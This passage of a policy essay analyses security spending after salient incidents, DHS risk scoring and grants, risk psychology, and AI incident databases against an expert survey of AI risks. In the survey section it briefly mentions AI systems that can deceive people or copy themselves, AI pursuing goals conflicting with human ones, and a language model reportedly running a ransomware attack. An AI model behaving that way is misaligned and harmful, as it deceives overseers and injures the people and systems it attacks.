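| Air marshals | $1.2 billion | 1% | 2.4 a year |
| Barriers, twice the armed pilots, a quarter of the marshals | $357.5 million | 6% | 1 every 8 years |

Like the earlier break-even figures, the figure of 2.4 attacks a year is based on having no security at all, and the other layers would stop most of those attacks. Without the rounding, the marshals break even if one plot gets past all the other layers about every four years. They would stop only a tenth of those plots, so at that rate about two would have succeeded in the decade after 2001, but none did.

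The last row is the policy that Stewart and Mueller suggest considering. It costs less than a third as much as the existing marshals and armed pilots together, and by the same arithmetic it removes 5.8% of the risk, compared with their 2.2%. Keeping all the marshals as well would cost another $900 million a year and remove a further 0.1%. The figures support an even deeper cut to the marshals. With none, the barriers and the extra pilots would cost $57.5 million, still remove about 5.8% of the risk, and break even at one attack every 50 years.

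These percentages are judgements, and the multiplication assumes that the layers fail independently. Marshals also have one advantage over a gate, because the service can move them at short notice when a new threat appears. But the gap in cost is so wide that the order would stay the same even if the marshals cost half as much and the barriers and armed pilots cost twice as much.

So the same incident produced two narrow fixes. The doors were an excellent purchase because they are cheap and work on every flight, while the other fix was a poor one.

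### How the Department of Homeland Security scored risk

The Department of Homeland Security had to compare places as well as measures. For its 2007 grants, it gave each state and large city a risk score out of 100. *Distribution of Homeland Security Grants in FY2007 and P.L. 110-53* (Reese and Maguire, 2008) reports that the likelihood of an attack, which the department called threat, could contribute at most 20 points. How exposed a place was (vulnerability) and how much damage an attack would do (consequence) could together contribute 80.

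Officially, the department multiplied threat, vulnerability and consequence. But the Congressional Research Service's *The Department of Homeland Security’s Risk Assessment Methodology* lists weights that look like parts of a sum: 20% for threat, 40% for population, 20% for the economy, 15% for infrastructure and 5% for national security. In a product, the weight on threat would not affect the ranking, since doubling it would double every place's score. The department also, in effect, set vulnerability to one everywhere, so differences in vulnerability did not affect the ranking. The department kept the exact formula secret, but Mueller and Stewart conclude that it often added likelihood and damage together.

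An example with two invented targets shows why this matters. Suppose each threat point means a 0.1% chance of attack per year, and each damage point means $10 million in losses.

| Target | Threat (out of 20) | Damage (out of 80) | Sum | Product | Expected harm per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical plant | 1 | 70 | 71 | 70 | $0.7 million |
| Railway station | 15 | 40 | 55 | 600 | $6 million |

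Adding the points ranks the plant above the station, even though multiplying them correctly shows that the station's expected harm is more than eight times as large. Adding can also give a score of 80 to a target that nobody would ever attack. It would be valid if the points worked like earthquake magnitudes, with each extra point meaning that an attack is a fixed number of times likelier or more damaging, because adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the original quantities.

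A correct ranking doesn't show whether any spending is worthwhile. Suppose a measure costs $2 million a year and halves the risk at the station, preventing $3 million of harm a year. It is worth buying. If each threat point instead stands for a chance of only 0.001%, the scores don't change and the station still ranks first, but the measure prevents only $30,000 of harm a year and still costs $2 million. Mueller and Stewart observe that New York is more likely than Columbus, Ohio, to be hit by either terrorists or a tsunami. The government would still want to know how likely a tsunami is before paying to protect New York from one.

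Congress asked the National Research Council, part of the national science academies, to examine the department's methods. The council's *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis* (2010) judged the models of floods, earthquakes and hurricanes to be near the state of the art. Analysts had long records to work from and could check their predictions against real disasters. Even in mature fields like this, estimates are often uncertain by a factor of three to ten. The committee behind the review wrote that most of the department's other risk analyses deserved "only low confidence". Estimates of the terrorist threat came from whichever experts were available, and the committee wanted the department to record the experts' assumptions and check whether they proved right.

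Multiplying threat, vulnerability and consequence would not have fully solved the problem. The committee found the product inadequate for terrorism because the three depend on one another. Brown and Cox had made a similar argument about attackers who adapt.

The National Research Council also reported that the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), which runs the grants, had cut the weight on threat from 20% to 10% in some programmes, so that the results would depend less on guesses about what terrorists would do next. FEMA's concern was reasonable, because a model built on known plots will miss a new kind of attack. But the change gave likelihood even less weight because it was hard to estimate, which is close to making probability neglect a rule. An official who cannot tell which cities terrorists prefer can fairly treat them as equally likely targets. That assumption helps to divide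 a fixed budget but not to decide how large the budget should be.

### Dividing the grants among the states

The federal government awarded more than $50 billion in preparedness grants to state and local governments between 2002 and 2018, according to *Homeland Security Grant Program* (2018), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor. The formula for dividing the main grant among states predates the September 11 attacks. *Grant Funding to State and Local Governments and Systematic Assessment of Vulnerability* (Brunet, 2005) traces it to a 1999 programme that gave the states about $52 million for equipment and planning. The attacks made the programme much larger, but Congress kept the formula and wrote it into the Patriot Act in 2001.

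The law guaranteed 0.75% of the total to each of the fifty states, the District of Columbia and Puerto Rico, and 0.25% to each of four smaller territories. These guarantees took up 40% of the money, and the department chose to distribute the other 60% by population, so no part of the formula measured the risk of terrorism. A separate grant for large cities, which began in 2003, took threat into account.

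The Congressional Research Service calculated that in 2004 Wyoming received $28.34 per resident in security grants, while New York received $4.10 and California $3.73. The 9/11 Commission, which Congress had set up to investigate the attacks, argued that year that the grants should be based only on risk and vulnerability, and wrote that "Congress should not use this money as a pork barrel."

The gap per person makes the waste look larger than it was. Brunet points out that giving Wyoming's entire 2003 grant to California would have provided only 45 cents more per Californian. The Commission itself understood the argument for the guarantees, that every state needs some basic capacity to respond to emergencies. A first set of equipment in a state that has none might also remove more risk per dollar than another set in New York, but nobody had shown whether it did. In 2007 the Congressional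 Research Service listed, as an option for Congress, a study of what roughly $12 billion of these grants had achieved.

In August 2007 Congress passed a law that required the department to allocate the grants by risk and expected effectiveness, and cut the guaranteed minimum for a state from 0.75% to 0.375%. The cut was smaller than it looked because the old percentage applied only to the state programmes, while the new one applied to the state and city programmes together. Figures in Reese and Maguire show that 0.75% of $900 million in 2007 and 0.375% of the $1.8 billion authorised for 2008 both came to $6.75 million.

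Later budgets weakened the reform further. The minimum now depends on both programmes, but the money for it comes only from the state programme, which shrank faster than the city one. GAO found that by 2018 only 55% of the state money depended on the risk model, although the law calls the formula risk-based. Guaranteed minimums made up the other 45%, up from 40% before the reform. In 37 states the grant was mainly the legal minimum. New Mexico's grant in 2012 was $2,801,000, of which $56,000 came from its risk score. Cities have no guaranteed minimum, so the guaranteed share of both programmes together was lower, and it fell from about 22% in 2007 to 19% in 2018.

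The rest of the money depended on scores that FEMA had not properly tested. GAO found no documented reason for the weights in the 2018 model, which were 25% for threat, 25% for vulnerability and 50% for consequence. FEMA had not fully examined how changes to the model would alter the scores, although GAO had found in earlier years that a small change could add one city to the funding list and remove another. Outside experts had not reviewed the model either, although the National Research Council had recommended such a review eight years earlier. FEMA agreed to all three of GAO's recommendations but asked GAO to treat the one on documentation as already done.

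The model also changed in response to incidents. Officials told GAO that earlier versions favoured cities with dense clusters of tall buildings because they were based on attacks like 9/11. In 2018 FEMA gave density less weight and added a measure of places where crowds gather, to reflect attacks by individuals. This was more a late correction than an overreaction, since guns had already caused most deaths from Islamist terrorism in the United States in the years after 9/11. The same year FEMA added a measure of isolation, with a weight of 2%, after the 2017 hurricanes showed how long help takes to reach distant territories. Isolation could also matter after a terrorist attack, but FEMA had no documented reason for choosing 2%.

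The city grants have no guaranteed minimum, but they still depend on each area's risk relative to the others. Congress has asked FEMA to fund the urban areas that together account for up to 85% of the country's risk, and 32 of them received money in 2018. If the danger of terrorism fell by 90% everywhere, the same 32 would still qualify.

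## Why do salient incidents move budgets and laws?

The air marshals and the city grants outlasted the alarm that produced them. After 9/11, some Americans drove instead of flying, but the extra driving stopped within about a year, while security budgets went on rising. Psychologists can explain the alarm. People judge a danger by how easily they remember examples of it, and fear makes them pay less attention to how likely it is. To explain the budgets, we also need to know how alarm spreads, when legislators act on it, and what voters reward.

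### Judging risk by what comes to mind

People often judge how common something is by how easily they can think of examples, a habit psychologists call the *availability heuristic*. It usually works because common things are easier to remember, but it fails when something other than frequency makes the examples memorable. Tversky and Kahneman (1973), in *Availability*, played people recorded lists of 39 names, each with 19 famous people of one sex and 20 less famous people of the other. Of the 99 listeners asked whether they had heard more men or more women, 80 wrongly chose the sex with the famous names. Other listeners wrote down the names they remembered, and on average recalled 12.3 of the 19 famous names and 8.4 of the other 20.

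People make the same mistake when they estimate real dangers. *Availability*, an online essay on Read the Sequences, describes a 1978 study by Sarah Lichtenstein and colleagues. Their subjects thought that accidents killed about as many people as disease, and that murder was more common than suicide. In fact, disease killed about sixteen times as many people as accidents, and suicide was twice as common as murder.

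Memories of an incident also fade, whether or not the danger does. *Probability Neglect* (Sunstein, 2002) cites research showing that people on flood plains are far less likely to buy insurance if there has been no recent flood. The share of people with earthquake insurance jumps after an earthquake and then falls steadily.

Availability can also lead people to prepare for too small a disaster. Tversky and Kahneman quote the geographer Robert Kates, who studied how people manage flood plains and called these people "prisoners of their experience". The worst flood they had recently seen seemed to limit the losses they worried about. Someone who thinks this way will spend too much on a repeat of the last flood and too little on a larger one.

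### When fear crowds out probability

Availability makes a vivid event seem more likely than it is. With probability neglect, people may know that the event is unlikely and still react almost as strongly as if it were likely. Better statistics might correct the first mistake but would do little about the second. Sunstein admits that the two are often hard to tell apart in practice.

His main evidence is an experiment by Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee, who asked people what they would pay to avoid a chance of losing $20. The median answer was $1 when the chance was 1% and $18 when it was 99%. When the threat was a painful but harmless electric shock, the medians were $7 and $10 for the same two probabilities. Making the shock 99 times as likely raised the amount people would pay to avoid it by only about 43%.

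Fear may not be the whole explanation, because anyone can multiply $20 by a probability, but a shock has no dollar value to multiply. Sunstein's own experiment avoids this problem by keeping the harm the same and changing only the description. He asked 83 law students how much they would pay to eliminate a cancer risk from arsenic in drinking water. Some read only that it was a risk of cancer, while others read a gruesome account of the disease.

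| Description of the cancer | Average payment, risk of 1 in a million | Average payment, risk of 1 in 100,000 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | $71 | $194 | 173% |
| Gruesome | $133 | $241 | 81% |

The gruesome description seems to have made the students less sensitive to probability, but the difference between the two increases is not statistically significant. The experiment is better evidence that people respond weakly to probability even when calm. Overall, a tenfold rise in risk only about doubled what the students would pay. Howard Kunreuther and colleagues, whom Sunstein also cites, found that people would pay about the same insurance premium whether the risk was one in 100,000 or one in ten million.

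Peter Sandman and colleagues found stronger evidence about emotion when they compared reactions to nuclear waste and to radon, a natural gas that seeps into houses. People felt much more threatened by the waste even when the risks were identical. The difference in outrage had about as much effect as a 4,000-fold difference in risk. This may help explain why the Environmental Protection Agency gave radon less attention than its staff thought it deserved.

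### Extra deaths on the road after 9/11

The experiments mostly measured what people said they would do. After the 2001 attacks, the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer searched traffic records for the effects of fear. He suspected that Americans had driven instead of flying to avoid what he calls a *dread risk*, an unlikely event that kills many people at once.

*Out of the Frying Pan into the Fire* (Gigerenzer, 2006) reports that airline passenger miles were 20% lower in October 2001, the month after the September 11 attacks, than a year earlier. Driving had been growing by 0.9% a year before the attacks and grew by about 3% in the twelve months after them. The rise was steepest on rural interstate highways, where people make many of their long trips.

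To estimate the deaths, Gigerenzer averaged the number of fatal crashes for each calendar month from 1996 to 2000 and added nine, because the early months of 2001 had run slightly above the average. Every month from October 2001 to September 2002 exceeded this baseline, by a total of 1,505 fatal crashes. At 1.06 deaths per fatal crash, that makes 1,595 deaths, six times the 256 people he counts as killed aboard the four hijacked planes. After a year, both driving and fatal crashes returned to normal.

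The surplus averages about 125 crashes a month, roughly as large as the biggest departures from the average in the five earlier years. One such month would mean little, but twelve in a row are hard to attribute to chance. The cause is less certain. Driving grew about two percentage points faster than before, while fatal crashes were about 4% above normal, so the extra miles explain only about half of the surplus unless they were unusually dangerous.

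Other researchers have reached very different conclusions. Su, Tran and colleagues, in *Driving under the influence (of stress)*, reanalysed Gigerenzer's earlier estimate of 353 deaths in the last three months of 2001 and found no significant national rise in driving or deaths. They did find a regional effect, which they attribute to stress among people who lived closer to the attacks. Blalock, Kadiyali and Simon (2009), in *Driving fatalities after 9/11*, allowed for weather, road conditions and existing trends, and put the toll at 327 deaths a month in late 2001, whereas Gigerenzer's 2006 figures imply about 112. They think the total may have reached 2,300.

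National totals cannot show that the people who died on the roads would otherwise have flown. *Dread Risk, September 11, and Fatal Traffic Accidents* raises the possibility that Gigerenzer had therefore committed the ecological fallacy of drawing conclusions about individuals from figures for a whole population. Mueller and Stewart attribute some of the extra driving to the inconvenience of airport screening. But the extra driving ended after the first year while screening continued, which suggests that fear caused much of it.

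Whether avoiding a feared form of transport kills people depends on what they do instead. After bombs on Madrid's commuter trains killed about 200 people in 2004, Spaniards took fewer trains for two months, but they did not drive more and road deaths did not rise. Gigerenzer suggests this was because Spain had less of a car culture, better public transport and long experience of terrorism. *Terrorism, dread risk and bicycle accidents* (Ayton, Murray and Hampton, 2019) finds that Londoners used the Underground less after the 2005 bombings and links the change to a rise in bicycle accidents.

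### How alarm spreads

Fear can grow without any new evidence of danger, through a process that *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (Kuran and Sunstein, 1999) calls an *availability cascade*. Most people know little about a hazard such as toxic waste, so they take other people's worry as a sign that it is serious, and their own worry then gives others more reason to worry. People with doubts may keep quiet for fear of seeming callous, which makes the agreement look wider than it is. The news covers the story because people are talking about it, and the coverage makes the danger easier to remember. Activists can start a cascade deliberately, and Kuran and Sunstein accept that such campaigns sometimes do good.

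One of their cases is Love Canal, an old chemical dump in Niagara Falls, New York, that began leaking in the late 1970s. Quillette's *How Availability Cascades Are Shaping Our Politics* (2020) retells their account, in which officials measured the chemicals and found the leaks too small to harm anyone. Residents led by Lois Gibbs campaigned for help anyway, and the story became national news. President Jimmy Carter declared an emergency, the government moved hundreds of families, and in 1980 Congress passed the Superfund law to clean up hazardous waste sites nationwide.

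The officials were less calm than this version suggests. New York's health commissioner declared an emergency at Love Canal in August 1978, so residents had an official reason to be afraid. The case shows how worry about one dump can produce a law covering thousands. It is weaker evidence that the worry was mistaken, or that many people were hiding their doubts, which is hard to observe. It also cannot show how often alarms start and then die out, because those that do are rarely documented.

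Kuran and Sunstein propose giving civil servants more protection from sudden public demands and creating a public database of scientific information about risks. The database might stop people from copying one another's mistakes, but it would do less for people who are frightened even though they know the probability of harm is low.

### When a disaster changes the law

Legislators can attend to only a few problems at a time. To find out how problems get legislators' attention, the political scientist John Kingdon interviewed people who worked on American health and transport policy in the late 1970s. He concluded that problems, proposals and political conditions develop largely independently. Specialists may work on a proposal for years before anyone in power wants it. When a pressing problem, a ready proposal and a favourable political mood coincide, a *policy window* opens, usually briefly.

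A disaster can create the opportunity to pass a law, but the proposal may have been written long before, because specialists attach their existing proposals to the problem that everyone is now discussing. Disasters also matter more in some fields than in others. According to a summary of Kingdon's book on MIT OpenCourseWare, his interviewees mentioned crises more often in transport than in health, partly because the harm from a transport disaster is concentrated in one event.

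Birkland's *After Disaster* compares what followed earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. Congress had failed for fourteen years to agree on an oil spill cleanup law. Then the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground in Alaska in March 1989, television showed the oil on the shore, and Congress passed the law the next year. The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant had less concrete results. Birkland points out that its effects were intangible and that the two sides of the nuclear power debate had already settled into fixed positions.

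He also studied congressional testimony. According to lecture slides about the book on MIT OpenCourseWare, witnesses at hearings about a particular earthquake talked mainly about relief, while those at other earthquake hearings talked about the national programme for reducing earthquake hazards. Hurricane witnesses talked about relief in both kinds of hearing. It seems that earthquake specialists had a programme to promote between disasters and hurricane specialists did not. Without a group promoting such a programme, a disaster may lead to little more than money for the victims.

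*Agenda Setting and the Policy Process* stresses that focusing events work differently at different times and in different fields. Many attract attention and then change nothing. Someone who starts with a list of laws and looks for the disaster behind each one will find plenty of disasters but miss all those that had no effect, so a fair test has to start with the disasters.

### Votes and blame

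Politicians have an electoral incentive to spend on disaster relief rather than preparedness. Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, compared federal disaster spending in American counties with the results of presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. When relief payments doubled before an election, the president's party gained about half a percentage point of the vote on average. Preparedness spending brought no such gain, although they estimate that a dollar of it prevents about $15 of future damage.

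The $15 estimate is based on past spending, and the next dollar could achieve less, although even a tenth of that return would cover the cost. Healy and Malhotra used records rather than an experiment, so the estimate may be too high if the counties that received preparedness money were better at limiting damage for other reasons.

Voters may care about preparedness more than these elections suggest. The 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief* summarises research by Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor, who found that voters supported spending on preparedness and relief about equally, while legislators typically assumed that voters preferred relief. This can be consistent with the election results, because a voter may favour flood defences in principle and still give nobody credit for a flood that did not happen. If legislators underestimate support for preparedness,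 they will spend too little on it even where voters would have rewarded it.

Officials also fear being blamed for a repeat. Mueller and Stewart, following the journalist James Fallows, argue that a politician who supports more security can cite a quiet year as proof that it works and an attack as proof that the country needs more. A politician who cuts security can never show that the cut was right, and will be blamed for any later attack. For example, even if cheaper measures could replace most air marshals, taxpayers would hardly notice the saving, and everyone would remember the cut if hijackers then took a plane.

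Mueller and Stewart think officials exaggerate this danger. In 2005 the United States let passengers carry short scissors again, and hardly anyone objected. Canada did not go to war after a bomb destroyed an Air India flight in 1985, killing 280 Canadians, about the same share of its population as the United States lost on 9/11. Britain spends proportionately much less than half what the United States does on domestic security, apparently without hurting its politicians.

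The scissors case is weak evidence because no attack with scissors followed, so nobody was blamed for one. Britain is better evidence because terrorists attacked London in 2005. Even so, an attempt in 2013 to allow more items onto American planes failed. Thirteen years after the shoe bomb, American airports still made ordinary passengers between 13 and 74 take off their shoes. Officials who expect blame will keep an old measure even after the public has stopped thinking about the incident that led to it.

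### What each cause predicts

Each of these causes should leave a different pattern. For comparison, the last row of the table describes people who simply learn from an incident.

| Cause | Timing | Scope | What happens later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Availability | Concern jumps after a vivid event | Repeats of that event, at about the same size | Concern fades as memories do |
| Probability neglect | Concern rises when people picture the harm | The most frightening outcome, however unlikely | Reassuring statistics have little effect |
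| Dread | People change their behaviour at once | The activity that the event made frightening | Old habits return, within months or about a year |
| Availability cascade | Concern grows with publicity, without new evidence | Can spread from one case to a whole class of hazards | Concern fades when the coverage stops, but a law may remain |
| Policy window | A law passes soon after the event or not at all | Often a proposal older than the event | The window closes, and many events leave no law |
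| Voters' rewards | Money arrives after the harm | Victims and visible repairs | Preparedness stays short of money until the next disaster |
| Fear of blame | Officials act quickly to prevent a repeat | Failures that people would recognise as a repeat | Measures stay in place after concern has faded |
| Learning from evidence | Concern rises when the event reveals something new | Every hazard that the new evidence bears on | Concern falls only when new evidence lowers the risk |

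A fast response to an AI incident would fit nearly every row, so speed alone doesn't show that anyone overreacted. Scope and decay are more informative. Concern that fades while the systems remain just as dangerous points to availability or dread, and an AI bill whose main provisions predate the incident points to a policy window. A rule that survives long after the incident is harder to interpret, because officials may be keeping it out of fear of blame or because the risk remains. Distinguishing between these reasons requires an estimate of what the rule still prevents.

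## Do AI incident records show where the expected harm lies?

Judging what a rule still prevents means estimating how much harm would happen without it. For AI, the obvious starting point is the public record of past incidents, though its counts depend on what journalists report and how much people use AI, and it contains few cases of the harms that experts expect to be worst.

### How an event gets into the records

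The AI Incident Database, maintained by the Responsible AI Collaborative, is the collection of incident records researchers use most. It covers alleged cases in which an AI system played a part in harm or near harm to people, property or the environment. Members of the public submit news reports, and editors review them and number each new incident. The numbers had reached 1,618 by summer 2026.

MIT's incident tracker takes its cases from the AI Incident Database rather than collecting its own. According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?*, a language model sorts 1,600 of these incidents by risk, cause and severity. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that uses software to gather cases from news articles. It lists about 19,350 incidents and hazards, roughly twelve times as many as MIT's tracker.

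These projects define "incident" differently. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) notes that the OECD's definition requires actual harm, while the AI Incident Database also accepts near harm. The paper also lists basic unsettled questions, such as whether a recurring failure is one incident or many, and how to count a single fault that harms many people.

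*AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) lists the 148 incidents that the database added from May to July 2026, and each counts as one incident, whatever its scale. One entry concerns a resident of Indore, India, who reportedly lost about $2,000 to a caller with a cloned voice. Another concerns a scam platform reportedly linked to $75 million in proceeds. A third concerns the reported failure of Google's earthquake alert system to send urgent warnings to millions of people in 2023.

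The editors' interests also shape the list. Daniel Atherton, who compiled it, noticed AI-generated videos around Kosovo's election and searched older local news for similar cases. As a result, 14 of the 25 incidents he groups as political influence operations come from Kosovo, which has fewer than two million people. He warns readers not to treat such clusters as a measure of how often harm occurs.

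Few recorded incidents come from the organisations that run the systems. *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance* (Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz, 2026) examined 480 incidents from 2020 to 2026, leaving out scams and other deliberate misuse. Internal monitoring had detected only 24 of them, or 5%. Journalists, users, researchers, regulators and courts revealed the rest. Companies may catch a larger share of their failures than this, because faults they find and fix quietly don't enter the database.

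### Why the counts rise with use

Booth (2026) reported in TIME that the number of AI incidents in the database grew by 50% a year from 2022 to 2024, and that 2025 had passed the 2024 total by October. Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, explain why such figures do not show that AI is becoming more dangerous to use. A count depends on three quantities:

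reported incidents = uses × harms per use × share of harms reported

Suppose people use a system 100 million times in a year, one use in 100,000 causes harm, and journalists report 1% of the harms. That makes 1,000 harms and 10 reports. The next year, use quadruples, each use becomes half as likely to cause harm, and journalists take more interest and report 2% of the harms. There are now 2,000 harms and 40 reports, so reports have quadrupled even though each use is safer.

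Total harm has still doubled in this invented example, and expected harm depends on the total, so growth in use is a reason for concern even when the technology is improving. Judging whether safety measures are working, however, requires the harm per use. Anyone who relies on the count of reports will overestimate the growth of both total harm and harm per use.

Abraham and colleagues tested the AI Incident Database against data on self-driving cars, one of the few cases where better data exist. California requires companies that test such cars on its roads to report every collision within ten days and the miles driven each year. From January 2019 to February 2025, the state received up to 22 collision reports a month, while the database recorded zero to four incidents a month. The correlation between the two monthly series was 0.123, so one explains about 1.5% of the variation in the other.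 Allowing for reporting delays did not strengthen the correlation much.

They also used each series to classify every month into one of six phases, such as "rapid expansion", much as health agencies describe an epidemic. The two classifications agreed in 15% of months, compared with about 10% expected by chance.

The comparison is a little unfair to the database. The database includes incidents outside California and in Teslas with a human supervising, while the state's reports include minor bumps that no newspaper would cover. A record that missed the bumps but caught every serious crash would still be useful for estimating harm. But the test does not support the common practice of reading trends from the counts. People who work on the database and on the software behind MIT's tracker helped write the paper.

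Abraham and colleagues used the state's mileage figures for December 2020 to November 2024 and found that the number of incidents in the database stayed flat while incidents per million miles fell. They take this as a sign that more driving, rather than more dangerous driving, kept the number up. The fall is not statistically significant, so it illustrates how incident counts can hide a change in the rate, but it is weak evidence that the cars became safer.

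Most kinds of AI harm have no measure of use comparable to miles driven. For deepfakes (fake videos, images or voices made with AI), the researchers had to estimate use from how many programmers had bookmarked eight deepfake tools on GitHub. After adjusting for estimated use and public interest, they dated the rise in deepfake incidents to March 2022, a year before the raw counts surged. But bookmarks are a weak substitute for the number of deepfakes people make, and the researchers treat the result as describing reporting rather than risk.

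Press coverage also draws on the records it helps to create. In February 2026 Atherton wrote on the database's blog that deepfake-enabled fraud was "now a default business model". Abraham and colleagues note that four days later a Guardian headline cited a "study" as finding that such fraud was taking place on an industrial scale. The claim may well be true, but the blog post was itself based largely on press reports, and this kind of circular reporting can start an availability cascade.

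### What the records contain

Atherton sorted the 148 newest incidents into ten groups.

| Group | Incidents |
|---|---|
| Scams, impersonation and fraud | 27 |
| Political influence operations | 25 |
| Errors in legal, policy and news documents | 19 |
| Robotaxis, robots and other physical systems | 18 |
| Fake sexual images | 12 |
| Privacy, identity and reputation | 12 |
| Chatbots linked to self-harm, violence or unsafe content | 11 |
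| AI agents and cybersecurity | 11 |
| Public-sector power and automated decisions | 8 |
| Jobs, prices and profiling | 5 |

The full collection has a similar pattern. TechRound reports that 179 of the 346 incidents logged in 2025 involved deepfakes. The MIT AI Risk Initiative finds that malicious actors account for more incidents than any other category, and that the vast majority of those are fraud, scams and targeted manipulation. It also finds that fraud's share of incidents rose every year from 2021 to 2025, while the share in which a system simply performed badly fell.

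The AI Incident Database also sorts part of its collection into MIT's 24 types of risk. The most common type is lack of capability or robustness, with 253 incidents, followed by fraud with 193, unfair discrimination with 115 and false information with 105. The order differs from MIT's because the database's editors have not classified every incident.

### What the experts expect

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of experts on the same 24 types of risk, which makes a comparison possible. The survey used the Delphi method, in which people answer the same questions several times and see one another's anonymous answers and reasons between rounds. Of the 272 experts, who came from 37 countries, 214 completed all three rounds, held in September, October and November 2025. Experts rated only the risks they said they knew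 about, so each risk had between 34 and 163 raters.

For each risk, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years. "Substantial" harm meant up to 99 deaths or losses of $1 million to $100 million, and "severe" harm meant up to a million deaths or losses of $100 million to $10 billion. "Catastrophic" harm started at a million deaths, $100 billion in losses, or a comparable non-financial harm, such as the collapse of democracy worldwide. The experts first assumed that governments and organisations would take no new measures against AI risks, and gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030.

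Saeri and colleagues rank the risks by average level, from 1 for negligible to 5 for catastrophic. This is a poor guide to expected harm because each step up the scale is a loss roughly a hundred times larger. A risk that is certain to cause $10 million of damage scores 3, and so does a risk with an even chance of causing no damage or $100 billion, although the second risk's expected harm is 5,000 times as large. The chance of catastrophe is a better guide, so the table lists the experts' top five risks in that order.

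| Type of risk | Average level | Chance of catastrophe by 2030 (95% interval) | Incidents on record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% (16.9–26.4%) | Few |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% (15.1–27.5%) | Few |
| Power centralization | 3.47 | 18.0% (12.1–24.8%) | At most 3 a year |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% (12.0–21.6%) | At most 3 a year |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% (8.9–18.1%) | 105 |
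| Unfair discrimination | Not in top five | Over 5% | 115 |
| Fraud and scams | Not in top five | Over 5% | 193 |
| Lack of capability or robustness | Not in top five | Over 5% | 253 |

"Dangerous capabilities" covers AI systems that can deceive people, design weapons or copy themselves, whether or not anyone intends the harm. "Competitive dynamics" means companies or countries racing to release AI before it is safe. The entries without exact counts come from an earlier edition of the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker*. The limit of three a year applies to all six social, economic and environmental risks combined.

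AI pursuing goals that conflict with human ones is missing from the top five only because those risks are ranked by average level. The experts gave it about a 17% chance of causing catastrophe, which is higher than their figure for false information.

### Why the two lists differ

Only false information is near the top of both lists, and that is partly because the same label covers different harms. Nine of the newest incidents concern errors that AI reportedly introduced into court filings or rulings, but an expert who gave false information a 12.8% chance of catastrophe was presumably thinking of something larger.

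Competitive dynamics and power centralization hardly appear in the records because they are conditions rather than events. If a company releases a faulty product to beat a rival and the product injures someone, the database's editors will classify the incident by the fault, so counting incidents cannot show how much of the harm came from competition. Sidhu and colleagues list this mismatch between categories of future risk and records of past events as an open problem.

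Some harm from weapons may already be happening without entering the records, because journalists covering a war rarely know which strikes involved AI. Thompson, in *A Global Perspective on AI Incident Management*, quotes an expert who believed that AI-enhanced drones had caused between 1,000 and 100,000 additional casualties in the war between Russia and Ukraine. The range is so wide that the estimate is little more than a guess, but even the low end would far exceed the harm recorded in almost any single entry in the database.

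The records may also understate the common harms. Saeri and colleagues first set the threshold for a financial catastrophe at $10 billion, but raised it because some of the risks already cause more damage than that every year. Fraud costing $10 billion a year would total $50 billion over five years, more than twice the $21.5 billion expected harm from a 21.5% chance of losing $100 billion. On these figures, the fraud would deserve more attention than the catastrophe.

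The survey cannot show which is worse because its top level has no upper limit. Losses of $100 billion and $10 trillion both count as catastrophic, as do a million deaths and human extinction. The expected harm from heavy-tailed losses like these depends mostly on how bad the worst cases are, which the experts did not estimate.

### How far to trust the experts

The percentages are beliefs that nobody can yet check against events, and they are very high. If the 18 risks were independent, a 10% chance for each would mean at least an 85% chance of one or more catastrophes by 2030. Saeri and colleagues warn against this calculation because a single disaster could belong to several categories. But even if the risks overlapped completely, the chance would be at least 21.5%.

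The experts may have overestimated. People who volunteer for a survey on AI risk are probably more worried than their colleagues, and in earlier studies specialists gave higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than forecasters with good track records did. Saeri and colleagues say their results are within a factor of ten of estimates on forecasting websites, so the 21.5% could still be about 2%. The ranking would still be right if every figure were too high by the same factor, but the factor may vary, because different experts rated different risks and those who study a danger may be the most inclined to exaggerate it. The intervals for the top five also overlap, so their order means little.

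The figures are harder to interpret because the definition of a catastrophe sets a much lower threshold for financial damage than for deaths. At the $10 million per life that American regulators sometimes use, a million deaths are worth $10 trillion, a hundred times the financial threshold of $100 billion. The attacks of 11 September 2001 would count as severe by their death toll but catastrophic by their cost of about $200 billion. An expert who thought mainly about money would therefore give a much higher chance of catastrophe than one who thought about deaths, even if they expected the same events. This affects the ranking if experts tended to think about money for some risks and deaths or democracy for others.

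Prominent incidents may also sway the experts. Each expert chose the three risks that concerned them most from the full list of 24. Overreliance on AI, which includes emotional dependence on chatbots, came eighth in this vote but twentieth by average severity. Saeri and colleagues suggest that news about risks outside people's own fields may explain the gap. The gap could also arise because everyone could vote, but only those who knew about a risk rated its severity. The Delphi method offers limited protection against the influence of prominent incidents. Anonymity stops people from deferring to a famous colleague, but sharing reasons between rounds can spread a vivid example as easily as a good argument.

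The experts also gave their last answers in November 2025. Since then, AI models have become much more capable, and the database now includes cases involving agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own. One of the newest is a ransomware attack that a language model reportedly ran in July 2026. The same experts would probably give higher figures for dangerous capabilities today. Some of that increase would reflect new evidence and some recent headlines, and a new survey could not easily separate the two.

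The survey also ranks risks rather than actions, and it has no questions about what any particular measure would cost or achieve. In a second scenario, where governments and organisations take "pragmatic and cost-effective" steps, the estimated chance of catastrophe fell from 16.6% to 7% for competitive dynamics, and to 12% for both dangerous capabilities and weapons. This suggests that the race between developers might be the easiest of the three risks to reduce, but each expert imagined a different set of steps.

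### Harms that have not happened yet

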